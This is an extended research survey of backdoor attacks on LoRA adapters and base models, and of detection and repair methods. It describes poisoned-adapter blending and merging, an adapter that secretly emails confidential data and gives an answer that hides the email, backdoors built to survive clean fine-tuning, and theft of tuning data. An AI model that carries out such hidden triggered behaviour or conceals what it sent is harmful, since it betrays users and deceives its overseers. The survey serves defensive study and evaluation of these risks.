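Many publishers release an adapter's weights but not its training data. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) show in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* that withholding the data doesn't prevent someone else from making a backdoored version. Their attacker starts with only the published files and documentation and tries to make a backdoored copy that does the same job as the original and has the same structure. The attacker can then publish the copy as an alternative.

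The attacker first has a language model invent inputs for the adapter's task and records the original adapter's answers. Inputs that activate new parts of the adapter are the most useful, and selecting for them produced between 330 and 2,517 examples, depending on the task. The attacker uses these to train a second, heavily poisoned adapter, then blends it with the original. For each of the adapter's r internal numbers, labelled i, the blended weights are

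**Wᵢ = cᵢ·Wᵢ(original) + (1 − cᵢ)·Wᵢ(poisoned)**

where cᵢ is larger if the number matters more to the adapter's normal answers. The parts that do most of the useful work therefore stay close to the original, and the backdoor goes mainly into the rest. By changing the values of c, the attacker can make the backdoor stronger or better hidden without more training.

Chen and colleagues tried this on six public adapters, using a single consumer graphics card and paid access to a commercial language model.

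| What the adapter does | Attack success | Same behaviour without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Judges whether content is safe | 82% | 7% |
| General conversation | 78% | 35% |
| Hides personal details in text | 77% | 18% |
| Answers medical questions | 67% | 34% |
| Writes satirical news in Russian | 94% | 14% |
| Writes database queries | 94% | 26% |

The adapters still performed their tasks about as well as before, but most of these backdoors are poorly hidden. Users would soon complain about a medical assistant that recommends one brand of medicine in a third of trigger-free tests. The safety judge's backdoor is the exception, because the original adapter already made the same mistake in 5% of trigger-free tests.

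Chen and colleagues call the method stealthy because it reduces these false triggers by 50% to 70% compared with earlier attacks. Much of that reduction comes from blending the two adapters in any way. When they simply averaged the adapters at a fixed ratio and got about the same attack success, false triggers were only 3 to 14 points more frequent than with the careful blend.

Their version of Fusion had success rates of 21% to 64%, compared with nearly 100% for Dong and colleagues' original. The adapters, triggers and training data all differed, so an attack that works almost perfectly on one adapter may work badly on another.

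Two of the three detectors in the study failed. One that looks for odd wording in the input caught at most 5% of triggers, and one that inspects adapter weights caught nothing. The third, which examines the model's internal signals as it runs, caught 72% and 89% of poisoned cases for two adapters whose trigger was a fixed sentence, but about a quarter or less when the trigger was a topic, such as basketball players.

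### An adapter that sends data out

An adapter's publisher normally can't send the trigger to a victim's private system or read its answers. *The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026) demonstrates a backdoor that needs neither ability. The victim is a researcher at a pharmaceutical company who uses a local assistant that can send email. When the researcher mentions confidential drug data, the model emails the data to an outside address, then gives a helpful answer that doesn't mention the email. Before sending it, the model writes out its plan in a section of its output that the chat window hides.

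The researcher supplies the trigger by doing their normal work. The outside address comes from the adapter's weights, so the attacker only has to wait for the email. But the attack requires a tool that can send information out, and Kaplan's email tool was a stand-in that sent nothing.

The software company Red Hat reproduced the demonstration in September 2026. The base model, from the Qwen family, has only 0.5 billion weights. Training on 270 examples, 130 of them poisoned, took about six minutes on one consumer graphics card and produced a 35 MB adapter. Some of the clean examples showed ordinary emails to colleagues, so the email tool kept working as users expected.

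The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not how reliable it is. Red Hat gives results for only four prompts. The adapted model leaked data on the two that contained confidential information and behaved properly on the other two, while the base model behaved properly on all four. A backdoor that fired only half the time would still have a one-in-four chance of firing on both prompts that contained confidential information.

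Kaplan gives no success rate and describes the model as deliberately weak. Kaplan's company sells software that monitors what agents do on a user's computer, and Red Hat sells the platform its article recommends as protection, so both have a commercial reason to stress the danger. Dong and colleagues' agent tests used 100 rewordings of one command and are better evidence of how often such an attack works.

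### What merging changes

Merging a backdoored adapter into its base model doesn't remove the backdoor, because the outputs stay the same apart from small rounding differences. Someone who downloads the merged model may not know that it ever had an adapter, and the person who merged and republished it may be unaware of the backdoor.

Combining several adapters is less predictable. With two adapters on the same base, a layer's output becomes

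**h = W0·x + λ₁·B₁·A₁·x + λ₂·B₂·A₂·x**

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly each adapter counts. The two can even fit in one ordinary adapter file, whose rank is the sum of the original ranks. If the first adapter contains a backdoor, its term is still present when the trigger appears. But the second adapter changes the same output, and these changes build up over dozens of layers. The backdoor may survive, weaken or disappear.

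All three happened when Dong and colleagues combined infected adapters with four sets of weights that others had trained. Plain poisoning succeeded close to 100% of the time before the combination and between 0% and 92% afterwards, depending on the base model, the weights it was combined with and the position of the trigger. Fusion, an attack they designed for such combinations, still succeeded between 80% and 100% of the time. A user who combines adapters may therefore happen to destroy a crude backdoor, but this isn't a reliable defence.

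The attack's success also depends on how much weight the poisoned version gets. When Chen and colleagues averaged a clean and a poisoned version of the safety judge, attack success rose from 16% to 39% and then 83% as they gave the poisoned version more weight. If users do the combining, they choose this weight, and the attacker can't ensure that it is high enough.

An attacker who combines the adapters before publishing them avoids this uncertainty. In *LoRATK*, Liu and colleagues train one backdoor adapter and merge it with many useful adapters, with no further training. The combined adapters keep both the backdoor and the useful skill. Infecting 100 adapters this way takes one training run and 100 merges, each of which is only arithmetic on two small files, whereas poisoning each adapter's data would take 100 training runs. The attacker can download the useful adapters for free from public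 model-sharing sites.

Earlier experiments by much the same group suggest why both can survive. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, added a backdoor to a mathematics adapter for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. They needed only 1% to 2% as many poisoned examples as there were examples in the adapter's original tuning data. The backdoored model mentioned Amazon in 92.5% of its answers to questions about OpenAI, while the model with the clean adapter never did. It scored 29.9% on a mathematics test, compared with 30.2% for the clean adapter.

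They then deleted the part of the adapter that modifies the feed-forward layers, which process each word's signal separately. Mentions of Amazon fell to 35%, but the mathematics score stayed at about 30%. The backdoor and the skill therefore seem to depend on partly different weights, which would make it possible to add one without erasing the other. However, the test is not demanding, because the base model scored 27.7% without any adapter and there was little skill to lose.

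Lelle also traced the filter's backdoor mainly to the feed-forward layers. Replacing the output of one feed-forward matrix in four neighbouring layers with the clean adapter's output cut attack success from 73% to 3%. The same replacement in one of the attention matrices never brought attack success below 47%. The experiment used only one clean and one poisoned adapter, but its result matches the earlier one on a different model and task.

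### Adapters that are unsafe only together

So far, each malicious adapter has contained a complete backdoor, which a good enough review of that file could in principle find. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) describes adapters that each pass review on their own but make a model unsafe when combined, so approving each file separately doesn't show that they are safe together.

A model-sharing site can't realistically test every combination. The number of pairs among n adapters is

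**n·(n − 1)/2**

so 1,000 adapters make 499,500 pairs. If a test takes one minute, a single computer can test the 1,000 adapters separately in less than 17 hours, but it needs 347 days for the pairs. There are more than 166 million groups of three, which would take over 300 years. Even this assumes one test per combination, although users can mix the same adapters in different proportions.

Testing is much easier for an individual operator, who only needs to test the combinations they use. Five adapters can form 26 combinations of two or more, and most operators would use only a few of them. A server that applies one adapter to each request, as multi-customer hosts usually do, creates no combinations. The risk falls mainly on people who merge adapters from several strangers and on those who download the result.

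### What the publisher still depends on

A malicious adapter does nothing until someone downloads it, runs it on a suitable base model and enters the trigger. Suppose 300 organisations load an adapter, one in ten of them enters the trigger once, and the backdoor works 80% of the time. It would then affect about 24 organisations. If the trigger is a secret phrase that nobody types by chance, the number could be zero unless the attacker finds a way to get the phrase into the model's input.

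The download step is the least studied. Dong and colleagues treat popularity as one of the attacker's goals and show that infected adapters can give good answers, but they did not measure whether anyone would choose one over its competitors. An excellent adapter from an unknown account may go unnoticed. Before their paper appeared in 2025, Dong and colleagues reported their findings to Hugging Face. On the company's recommendation, they then searched a platform for reporting vulnerabilities in AI software and found no reports of Trojan adapters. This is weak evidence that none had been published, because the usual tests don't reveal such backdoors.

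The experiments also used models that are small by current standards. The largest had 33 billion weights and dates from 2023, and most of the others had 8 billion or fewer. Lelle's results suggest that larger models need fewer poisoned examples, but they cover only two sizes from one model family.

The tasks were narrow as well. Lelle's filter answers with one of two words, so the backdoor only has to swap one for the other. It is probably harder to make a model carry out several steps in a setting the attacker has never seen. In the agent tests, a short command to fetch a script worked far better than a phishing email, even though Dong and colleagues knew exactly which tools the agent had and how the software described them to the model.

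## Can a user detect a backdoored adapter before loading it?

A user can sometimes detect a backdoored adapter, but not reliably. Several detectors have separated clean adapters from backdoored ones perfectly in published tests, mostly when the backdoors resembled those the detectors were designed to catch. Some did little better than guessing on a larger model or an unfamiliar trigger.

Lelle describes a user who has the adapter file and the base weights, knows what the adapter is supposed to do, and can try any input. The user may also have a clean adapter for the same task, if they trained one or trust someone who did. They don't have the training data, and they don't know the trigger or what it makes the model do.

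An ordinary malware scan doesn't help detect a backdoored adapter. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a backdoor is a conditional instruction the model has learned and holds in its weights, rather than malicious code it executes. A hash or signature shows only that the file is the one the publisher released, so it doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker.

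### How to judge a detector

A detector scores each adapter and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Recall is the share of backdoored adapters it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean adapters it flags. AUC measures how well the scores separate backdoored adapters from clean ones, and random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

An AUC of 1 means that some threshold would have separated the two groups in that test. The user can't tell from it where to put the threshold for other adapters. A test with few clean adapters can also miss a high false positive rate. A detector that wrongly flags half of all clean adapters has a one in sixteen chance of flagging none in a group of four.

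### Testing the adapter's behaviour

Behavioural testing means running the adapted model on chosen inputs. This requires loading the adapter, but the user can do so on an isolated machine before putting it to use.

Lelle tested the security filter from the previous section with 21 short phrases, called probes. The test puts each probe in front of every prompt injection in the test set and records r, the share of injections that the filter then labels harmless. With 60 injections, this takes 1,260 one-word answers per adapter. Two scores summarise the results:

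**gap = highest r − average r**

**mean = average r over all probes**

A large gap between the best probe and the average means that one phrase has an unusual effect, and a high average suggests that many phrases do. For a clean adapter, no probe got more than 2% of injections through. For an adapter with 20 poisoned examples, the best probe got 53% through and the average was 9%, a gap of 44 percentage points. With 25 poisoned examples, the best probe got every injection through and the average rose to 30%.

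To set thresholds, Lelle used 4 clean adapters and 30 backdoored ones with between 15 and 24 poisoned examples.

| Probes | AUC | Backdoored adapters caught, with no clean adapter flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All 21, including the exact trigger | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
| 20, without the trigger but with other RFC references | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
| 15, with no RFC references | 0.91 to 0.93 | 25 or 26 of 30, depending on the score |

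A real user would include the exact trigger only by luck, so the other two rows are more realistic. In the second row, the probes worked because the model had learned a rule about RFCs in general. The adapters missed in the third row were all trained on 19 or fewer poisoned examples, and at those counts the backdoor worked only 31% to 56% of the time on average. The recall figures are probably optimistic because the thresholds come from the same 34 adapters.

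The 0.025 threshold for the gap also worked on other base models without adjustment. Lelle applied it to seven adapters for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and four for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. It flagged all nine backdoored adapters and neither of the two clean ones.

The score probably transferred because it measures behaviour directly. A good filter lets almost no injections through, whatever model it runs on, so clean adapters have small gaps. The four clean adapters on the original model scored at most 0.025, and the clean adapters on the larger Qwen model and the Llama model scored 0.016 and 0.012. The lowest score for a backdoored adapter on the two new models was 0.168. The Llama result involved some luck, because the backdoored adapters had learned to respond to the word "per" and many of the probes happened to begin with it.

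Two clean adapters reveal little about false positives. A gap of 0.025 is one and a half injections out of 60, so a single extra mistake can change the result. In a later experiment with a longer list of probes, a clean adapter scored 0.031, above the threshold.

### When the probes miss the trigger

That later experiment tested three adapters backdoored with the longer trigger made of common words. When the probes included the trigger and close variants, the gaps were between 0.62 and 0.83. When they included nothing similar, the gaps fell to between 0.019 and 0.031, while the clean adapter scored 0.029.

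The mean did slightly better, flagging two of the three adapters and putting the third exactly on the threshold. The RFC backdoor had partly responded to citations of other technical authorities, so a user could find it by accident, but this backdoor responded to almost nothing except its own trigger. A user who tested all three adapters with a sensible list of citations, claims of authority and nonsense phrases could easily have approved them.

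A program can also search for suspicious phrases. Lelle tried a simple version on three clean adapters and three trained with 15 poisoned examples, and it separated them perfectly. Lelle calls this an easy test with full-strength backdoors, but in the main experiment, backdoors at that poison count had an average success rate of only 31%. Six adapters are also too few, because a useless score would rank all three backdoored adapters above all three clean ones by chance one time in 20.

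Another established method, STRIP, checks how stable a model's answers are when random text surrounds the trigger. It rated every clean adapter in the same group as more suspicious than every backdoored one. It also needs inputs that contain the trigger, which a user checking a stranger's adapter doesn't have.

*FloatDoor* (Eisenbarth, 2026) demonstrated LoRA adapters that misbehave only on a chosen type of hardware. Even a thorough test can miss such a backdoor if the user runs the test on other hardware, so tests should use the same platform as the finished system.

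### Looking for traces in the weights

Weight inspection looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in the adapter file without running the model, so the user doesn't have to guess the trigger. For each matrix i that the adapter modifies, with dᵢ rows and kᵢ columns, Lelle computes

**sᵢ = ‖Bᵢ·Aᵢ‖ / √(dᵢ·kᵢ)**

where ‖Bᵢ·Aᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This gives the typical size of one entry in the change. The adapter's score is the standard deviation of these values across its 196 matrices, which is high if the adapter changes some matrices much more than others. The calculation takes less than a second on an ordinary processor.

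This score reached an AUC of 1.000 on the 34 adapters for the 1.5-billion-weight model, ranking all 30 backdoored adapters above all 4 clean ones. It caught all six backdoored adapters that at least one behavioural score had missed without RFC probes. Lelle chose it from 19 candidates, but luck is unlikely to explain the result, because a random score would produce such a ranking only about once in 46,000 tries.

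However, the lowest backdoored score was only 1% above the highest clean one, and every adapter came from nearly the same training procedure. An honest publisher who trained for longer or with different settings could probably shift the score by more than 1%.

On the 7-billion-weight model, with 4 clean and 19 backdoored adapters, the AUC fell to 0.65, and no other statistic exceeded 0.70. The random seed used in training affected the score more than the poisoning did. Poisoning shifted the average score by about four standard deviations of the clean adapters' scores on the small model, but by only a quarter of a standard deviation on the larger one.

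Detection failed even when the backdoor was strong. The adapters with 15 poisoned examples let through 96% of triggered injections, but their average score was the same as that of the clean adapters. Some of the 19 adapters barely had a backdoor to find, since those with three poisoned examples let through only 6% on average.

The threshold also depends on the adapter's rank. At ranks 8 and 32, the score again separated three clean adapters from three backdoored ones. But the threshold from rank 16 flagged no adapters at rank 8 and every adapter at rank 32, including the clean ones. A user can read the rank from the configuration file, but needs several clean adapters of that rank on the same base model to find the right threshold. Lelle's clean adapters were also for the same task, and a user who can train several of those has little need to download one.

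### Detectors trained on many adapters

A detector can also learn from examples to recognize backdoored weights. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, built a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters and trained neural networks to tell them apart. Each network takes as input the whole change B·A for many matrices, which is more than a billion numbers for a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model.

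Sun and colleagues' detector correctly classified 98% to 100% of adapters held back from its training, across seven base models. The best older detector reached 88% on a text-classification task and 51% on free-form answers. Sun and colleagues report that their detector also worked on adapters with attacks, PEFT methods and ranks absent from its training data. It remained robust when they altered adapters with random noise or four standard techniques for fooling classifiers. An attacker who trains an adapter to avoid detection would be a harder test.

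Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduce each adapter to 20 numbers. The change B·A can be split into r independent directions, with strengths σ₁ to σᵣ in descending order. One of the numbers they use is the share of the strongest direction:

**E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)**

E is 0.5 for strengths of 4, 2, 1 and 1, and 0.25 for four equal strengths. The idea is that a backdoor should raise E, because a simple rule linking a trigger to a response needs only one strong direction. The detector computes E and four other statistics for each of the four attention matrices in one layer.

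For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights, a detector calibrated on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters made no mistakes when tested on 50 clean and 50 backdoored ones.

But the test closely resembled the calibration, because the backdoored adapters in both had the same two kinds of trigger and the same range of poisoning rates. The abstract lists code and classification among the test tasks, yet none of the clean test adapters came from either. In the more heavily poisoned Llama adapters, the strongest direction often pointed towards the attacker's chosen output word. The detector may therefore have learned to recognise these particular attacks rather than backdoors in general. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume the attacker doesn't try to evade the detector, and they call robustness to evasion an open problem.

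Their results seem to conflict with those of Lelle, who found that most measures of concentration did little better than guessing. Lelle also rejected the idea that a backdoor appears as a few strong directions, but this goes too far, because one of the measures did work in some cases. Entropy, which falls as the change becomes more concentrated, separated backdoored from clean small Qwen adapters with an AUC of 0.92 in the feed-forward layers. The two studies also used different kinds of adapters. Those of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues apparently changed only one layer's attention matrices, whereas Lelle's changed every layer and held the backdoor mainly in the feed-forward layers.

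Weight inspection also failed on the backdoored adapters of Chen and colleagues and of Dong and colleagues.

### Repairing a suspicious adapter

A user who suspects an adapter but still wants to use it can try to suppress the backdoor. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this while the model runs, leaving the base and adapter weights unchanged.

A model's refusal direction is the difference between its average internal signals on harmful requests and on harmless ones. One method measures this direction in the base model, then again with the adapter loaded. In one comparison, five backdoored adapters moved the direction further than one clean adapter did. The method's patch then adds a fixed amount of the base model's direction, plus a smaller correction for the adapter, to the signals in the last eight layers. Building the patch took about 15 seconds.

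The table shows attack success before and after the patch, averaged over five kinds of backdoor that switch off refusals.

| Base model | Adapters for mathematics | Adapters for common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77% → 39% | 74% → 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% → 40% | 75% → 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 78% → 50% | 79% → 71% |

The patch lowered the mathematics adapters' accuracy by about two percentage points. Three older defences, including further training on clean data, left average attack success between 72% and 80%. But a backdoor that works four times in ten is still dangerous. The patch is also sensitive to placement, since applying it to the middle layers instead of the last ones reduced mathematics accuracy to zero.

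The defence was much weaker against an attacker who trained the adapter with it in mind. On Llama 3 8B, the patch left attack success at 35% on average for ordinary backdoors and 62% for those adapted to the defence, although the rates were nearly the same before patching.

Because the patch pushes the model towards refusing, it would probably do nothing about a backdoor that makes a filter mislabel text or an assistant send an email. It might also make the model refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Huo and colleagues measured accuracy on mathematics and common-sense questions, which wouldn't reveal such refusals.

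Sun and colleagues had more success with fine-mixing, which blends the suspicious weights with clean ones from the original model. They tested it on one backdoored model, a film-review classifier, whose task was much simpler than open conversation. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 7.2%, and the classifier still labelled 96% of ordinary reviews correctly.

### What a warning means when backdoors are rare

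Suppose 1 adapter in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Among 1,000 adapters, it will flag the bad one 95% of the time and also flag about 10 of the 999 clean ones. That makes about 11 warnings, of which about one is right. In general,

**share of warnings that are right = p·R / (p·R + (1 − p)·F)**

- **p** is the share of adapters that have a backdoor.
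- **R** is the recall.
- **F** is the false-positive rate.

Here, a flagged adapter has an 8.7% chance of being backdoored. A clean result is more informative, because it lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000.

The false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1% for half the warnings to be right. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is no higher than that takes about 3,000 clean adapters with no false alarms. Lelle had four clean adapters for the main thresholds, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested each of their detectors on 50.

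Nobody knows the real share of backdoored adapters. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, or one in about 650,000. The main campaign hid a Windows remote-access program inside model files. This is ordinary malware, so the count doesn't include behaviour trained into the weights. If backdoored adapters were equally rare, the detector in the example would give about 6,500 false warnings for every backdoored adapter.

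A second test can help, depending on how the user combines the results. Lelle flags an adapter if either the behavioural or the weight score is too high, which catches more backdoors but also adds false positives. Requiring both tests to flag an adapter reduces false positives but misses more backdoors. If both tests had the rates in the example and made independent errors, about nine in ten flagged adapters would be backdoored, and recall would fall to 90%. Real tests may not be independent, since a clean adapter with an unusual training history could trigger both.

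The security company CrowdStrike also offers a "two-stage approach" to detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment, described in *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026). This is a vendor's claim about its own work, so before relying on the method, a buyer should ask how many clean adapters it wrongly flags and whether it was tested on different triggers from those used to develop it.

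The harm from a false warning depends on who receives it. A user choosing between several similar adapters loses very little by dropping the flagged one. A model-sharing site that scanned 100,000 adapters with the detector in the example would flag about 1,000 adapters from honest publishers along with 95 backdoored ones, and someone would have to investigate each of them without knowing the trigger.

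## What does control of the base model give an attacker?

Users who train their own adapters on checked data don't have to trust a stranger's adapter, but they still have to trust the developer of the base model. A malicious developer can plant a backdoor that reaches every system built on the model, or make the model leak the data that users later tune it on. Either attack has to survive training that the developer doesn't control and may know little about.

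### Why clean tuning can leave a backdoor in place

A customer's tuning data normally doesn't contain the trigger, so nothing in it teaches the model to respond to the trigger differently. The effect is easiest to calculate for a single linear layer. Suppose the layer computes h = W·x, and the trigger adds a vector t to the input. Each step of ordinary gradient descent on clean examples changes W by

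**ΔW = −η · Σᵢ gᵢ·xᵢᵀ**

- **η** is the learning rate.
- **xᵢ** is the layer's input for clean example i, and **xᵢᵀ** is the same list of numbers as a row.
- **gᵢ** measures how the error on example i changes as each output number changes.
- **Σᵢ** means the sum over all the examples.

The layer's response to the trigger, W·t, therefore changes by

**ΔW·t = −η · Σᵢ gᵢ·(xᵢ·t)**

If t is orthogonal to every clean input, every xᵢ·t is zero, so W·t stays as the attacker left it, however long the training lasts.

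LoRA doesn't change W, so the response to the trigger t changes only by (α/r)·B·A·t. Clean examples can't change A·t, for the same reason as before, so it keeps its random starting value. They do change B, so the product is usually nonzero by the end of training. The response to the trigger therefore changes as a side effect, but training doesn't target the backdoor.

Suppose a layer has three inputs and one output. The third input is zero unless the trigger is present, and the attacker has given it a weight of 4. Full fine-tuning multiplies each weight's update by its input, so the third weight stays at 4 if the training data doesn't contain the trigger. A rank-1 adapter might start with 0.1 as the third entry of A and end with 0.5 in B. With a scale of 1, this adds 0.05 to the third weight, making it effectively 4.05, and the backdoor still works.

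This explains why a backdoor can survive, but not why LoRA has preserved more backdoors than full fine-tuning in experiments. In the linear case, full fine-tuning preserves the response perfectly and LoRA doesn't.

The linear case also leaves out weight decay, which shrinks W·t even when no clean input affects it, and optimisers that rescale each weight's update separately, which can break the exact cancellation. A real trigger is rarely orthogonal to ordinary text, because a deep network mixes the signals from all the words in its input.

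### Early evidence that LoRA preserves backdoors

*PETA* (Hong and Wang, 2023) describes a backdoor designed to survive PEFT. The attacker simulates the customer's tuning while planting the backdoor, then discards the adapter used in the simulation and releases only the base model. The customer adds a new adapter and trains it on clean data. The base model was RoBERTa-base, a small model they used to classify text, and the trigger was input rewritten in biblical style.

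After LoRA tuning, the trigger switched the label in 87% of tests on offensive messages and almost 100% of tests on news articles. The simulation added little, since the same attack without it reached 82% and almost 100%. It helped more with inserted adapter layers, raising success on offensive messages from 85% to 97%. The attack also worked when the customer's adapter type or dataset differed from the attacker's, but the attacker always knew the customer's task.

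Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. They poisoned LLaMA, a 2023 model from Meta, so that a trigger in a film review would produce the attacker's chosen verdict, then tuned the model on clean reviews. They tested an attacker who had the customer's dataset and one who had only reviews from another source.

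| Trigger | Attacker's data | Attack success after LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | Other reviews | 100% | 33.7% |
| Rare word | Customer's dataset | 100% | 36.0% |
| Fixed sentence | Other reviews | 100% | 14.2% |
| Fixed sentence | Customer's dataset | 100% | 99.7% |
| Sentence structure | Other reviews | 70.9% | 47.2% |
| Sentence structure | Customer's dataset | 98.6% | 92.3% |

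LoRA preserved more of the backdoor in every row. But the widest gap, 100% versus 14.19%, almost disappeared when the attacker had the customer's dataset, so the size of the gap also depends on what data the attacker has.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that LoRA changes too few weights to overwrite the link between trigger and response. Their results for two prompt-based methods fit this explanation. On RoBERTa, attack success averaged 90% after P-tuning and 59% after a later version that trains more parameters. But the two versions also put those parameters in different parts of the network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training more of them.

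### What newer experiments found

More recent attacks can survive full fine-tuning too. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, planted backdoors in three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. They then tuned the models twice, as a customer might, once on clean data from the task the attacker had targeted and once on mathematics and programming, with some of the earlier data mixed in.

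Their attack, P-Trojan, looks for a trigger that makes backdoor training and honest training push the model in similar directions. After one small step of clean training,

**change in the backdoor's error ≈ −η · (g_b · g_c)**

where g_b and g_c are the gradients of the backdoor's error and the clean task's error. If their product is positive, honest training strengthens the backdoor. The attacker therefore wants the trigger to overlap with the clean task, whereas in the linear case the backdoor survived because there was no overlap.

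The table shows attack success at release and after both rounds of tuning.

| Type of backdoor | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words as the trigger | 46% → 0% | 87% → 2% |
| Trigger optimised only for success at release | 100% → 17% | 100% → 29% |
| Direct editing of the weights | 53% → 52% | 49% → 55% |
| P-Trojan | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

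The theory explains these results only in part. In one comparison, P-Trojan's two gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.60, compared with 0.20 for an ordinary trigger. Since 0.20 is positive, the theory predicts that clean training would slightly strengthen the ordinary backdoor, but its success rate fell from 100% to 70%. The theory's approximation holds only for small steps, and a full round of tuning moves the model much further.

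P-Trojan may also noticeably reduce a model's performance. After both rounds, the backdoored Qwen model solved 41% of the mathematics problems, compared with 59% for a clean model that had the same training. A customer who knew what score to expect might investigate. The loss did not occur on Llama, or on Qwen when the two rounds came in the opposite order.

The weight-editing row is harder to interpret. This attack links a trigger to a response by changing selected weights, without training on poisoned examples. Cui and colleagues report that it persisted almost completely on these two models, but this only means that its success rate stayed near its starting level of about 50%. If the target was one of the two possible verdicts on a review, a clean model could give that verdict about half the time anyway.

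Li and colleagues found that weight-editing attacks that worked on earlier models are less effective on modern open ones. They also tested backdoors meant to transfer from one language to another. Earlier work had reported near-perfect transfer in larger models, but the attack failed completely on the models Li and colleagues tested, which had 1 to 4 billion weights. An attack's published success rate may therefore be a poor predictor of how well it works on a newer or smaller base model.

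Agents can keep their backdoors after being tuned on thousands of clean examples. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) started with models that already had a backdoor, which made the agent send private information about the user or their task to an outside server when a trigger appeared. After they tuned the models on clean data, the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time on customer service tasks and 100% of the time on website tasks. For the website agent, the clean data came from the same source as the original training data, with the malicious examples removed.

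The starting models were poisoned with malicious examples, which made up half of the customer-service training data and a quarter of the website data. Someone who can only slip examples into another organisation's data could rarely reach these proportions, but the developer of a base model can choose any proportion.

A related test started with a more lightly poisoned model, trained on 5% malicious examples, and applied reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks. The agent's success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 35% to 45%, while the backdoor's stayed above 99%. The reward depended only on completing the task and the trigger never appeared, so training did not penalise the hidden behaviour.

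*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used input length as the trigger. Once the input passed a set number of tokens, the model revealed its system prompt, including prompts it had never seen in training. The researchers planted this behaviour using programming data and then tuned the model to classify news articles, after which attack success fell to about 40%. The tuned model was almost as accurate as one tuned from a clean base (91.55% compared with 91.68%), so an accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

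An attacker who can query such a system can try again with a different long input. If attempts succeed independently, three attempts give a 78% chance of getting the prompt. A long conversation can also activate a length trigger without the attacker's help. In another test by Wen and colleagues, the backdoor was meant to make the model email the conversation to an outsider. The model produced a suitable email command in 1% of conversations shorter than 500 tokens and 75% of those with 700 or more.

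### Why the results disagree

The same attack can succeed much more often on one model than on another. Zhao and colleagues tested an attack that used a fixed sentence as the trigger, with an attacker who didn't have the customer's data. After full fine-tuning, the attack succeeded 68% of the time on BERT, 9% on RoBERTa and 14% on LLaMA. Model size alone doesn't explain such differences, since Li and colleagues found that attack success doesn't rise or fall steadily with size.

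Whether a backdoor survives further tuning also depends on how its trigger relates to the clean data. Every input has a length, so ordinary tuning data can easily include long examples with honest answers, which contradict a length trigger. This may be why that backdoor weakened even though the new task was unrelated. P-Trojan's trigger also overlaps with clean data, but the attacker chooses it so that training on clean data supports the backdoor.

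Several experiments contradict the linear calculation's prediction that rare triggers are the safest choice for an attacker. Full fine-tuning removed most of the rare-word backdoor from LLaMA and nearly all of it from Cui and colleagues' larger models. Fine-tuning apparently changes a deep network's response to a rare phrase even when the tuning data doesn't contain that phrase, perhaps because training alters later layers that handle all text.

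How the customer tunes the model can affect how well a backdoor survives. In the P-Trojan experiment on Qwen, a second round of full fine-tuning without the earlier task's data reduced attack success to 67%. Success stayed at 100% when the tuning included some of that data or froze part of the network, both of which help a model keep its old skills.

LoRA probably has a similar effect because it freezes the whole base model. Cui and colleagues did not test LoRA, so the direct evidence comes mainly from the older text classifiers. A customer who chooses LoRA to save memory may therefore keep a backdoor that full fine-tuning would have happened to remove. Switching to full fine-tuning would still be a poor defence, because the customer can't know beforehand whether it will remove the backdoor.

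### Stealing the data a customer tunes on

A base model's developer can also steal the data a customer uses to tune it. In the attack by Zhang and colleagues, a secret request makes the tuned model repeat questions from that data. After releasing the base model, the attacker needs only query access to the tuned model, without its weights or the probability of each word. Attacks on joint training, by contrast, need the updates that training partners share.

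An attacker who controls the base model needs to know which services run on it. Many customers name their base model publicly. To identify the others, the attacker can train the base model to give a specific meaningless reply to a meaningless message, then send that message to a service and check for the reply. After the customer's tuning, a Qwen model still gave the reply 99% of the time and a Llama model 81% of the time, while models not trained this way never did.

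The attacker directs the theft by asking for questions that begin with a particular word. People start questions in a limited number of ways, so the attacker can take common opening words from public datasets. The 50 most common opening words covered 88.5% of the questions in a general tuning set and 96.4% in a financial one.

The attacker recovered up to 76.3% of the questions using only common opening words. An attacker who knew every opening word, and how many questions began with each, could recover 94.9% of the questions from a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. Larger models generally leaked more than smaller ones from the same family.

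These results take many queries. The practical attack sampled 2,000 replies for each opening word, so 50 words would require up to 100,000 replies. The 94.9% result took 200 replies per question, or a million in total. Rate limits may therefore work better against these attacks than against the copying attacks that need only 1,000 queries. At 1,000 replies a day, one account would take 100 days to collect 100,000, though an attacker could use several accounts.

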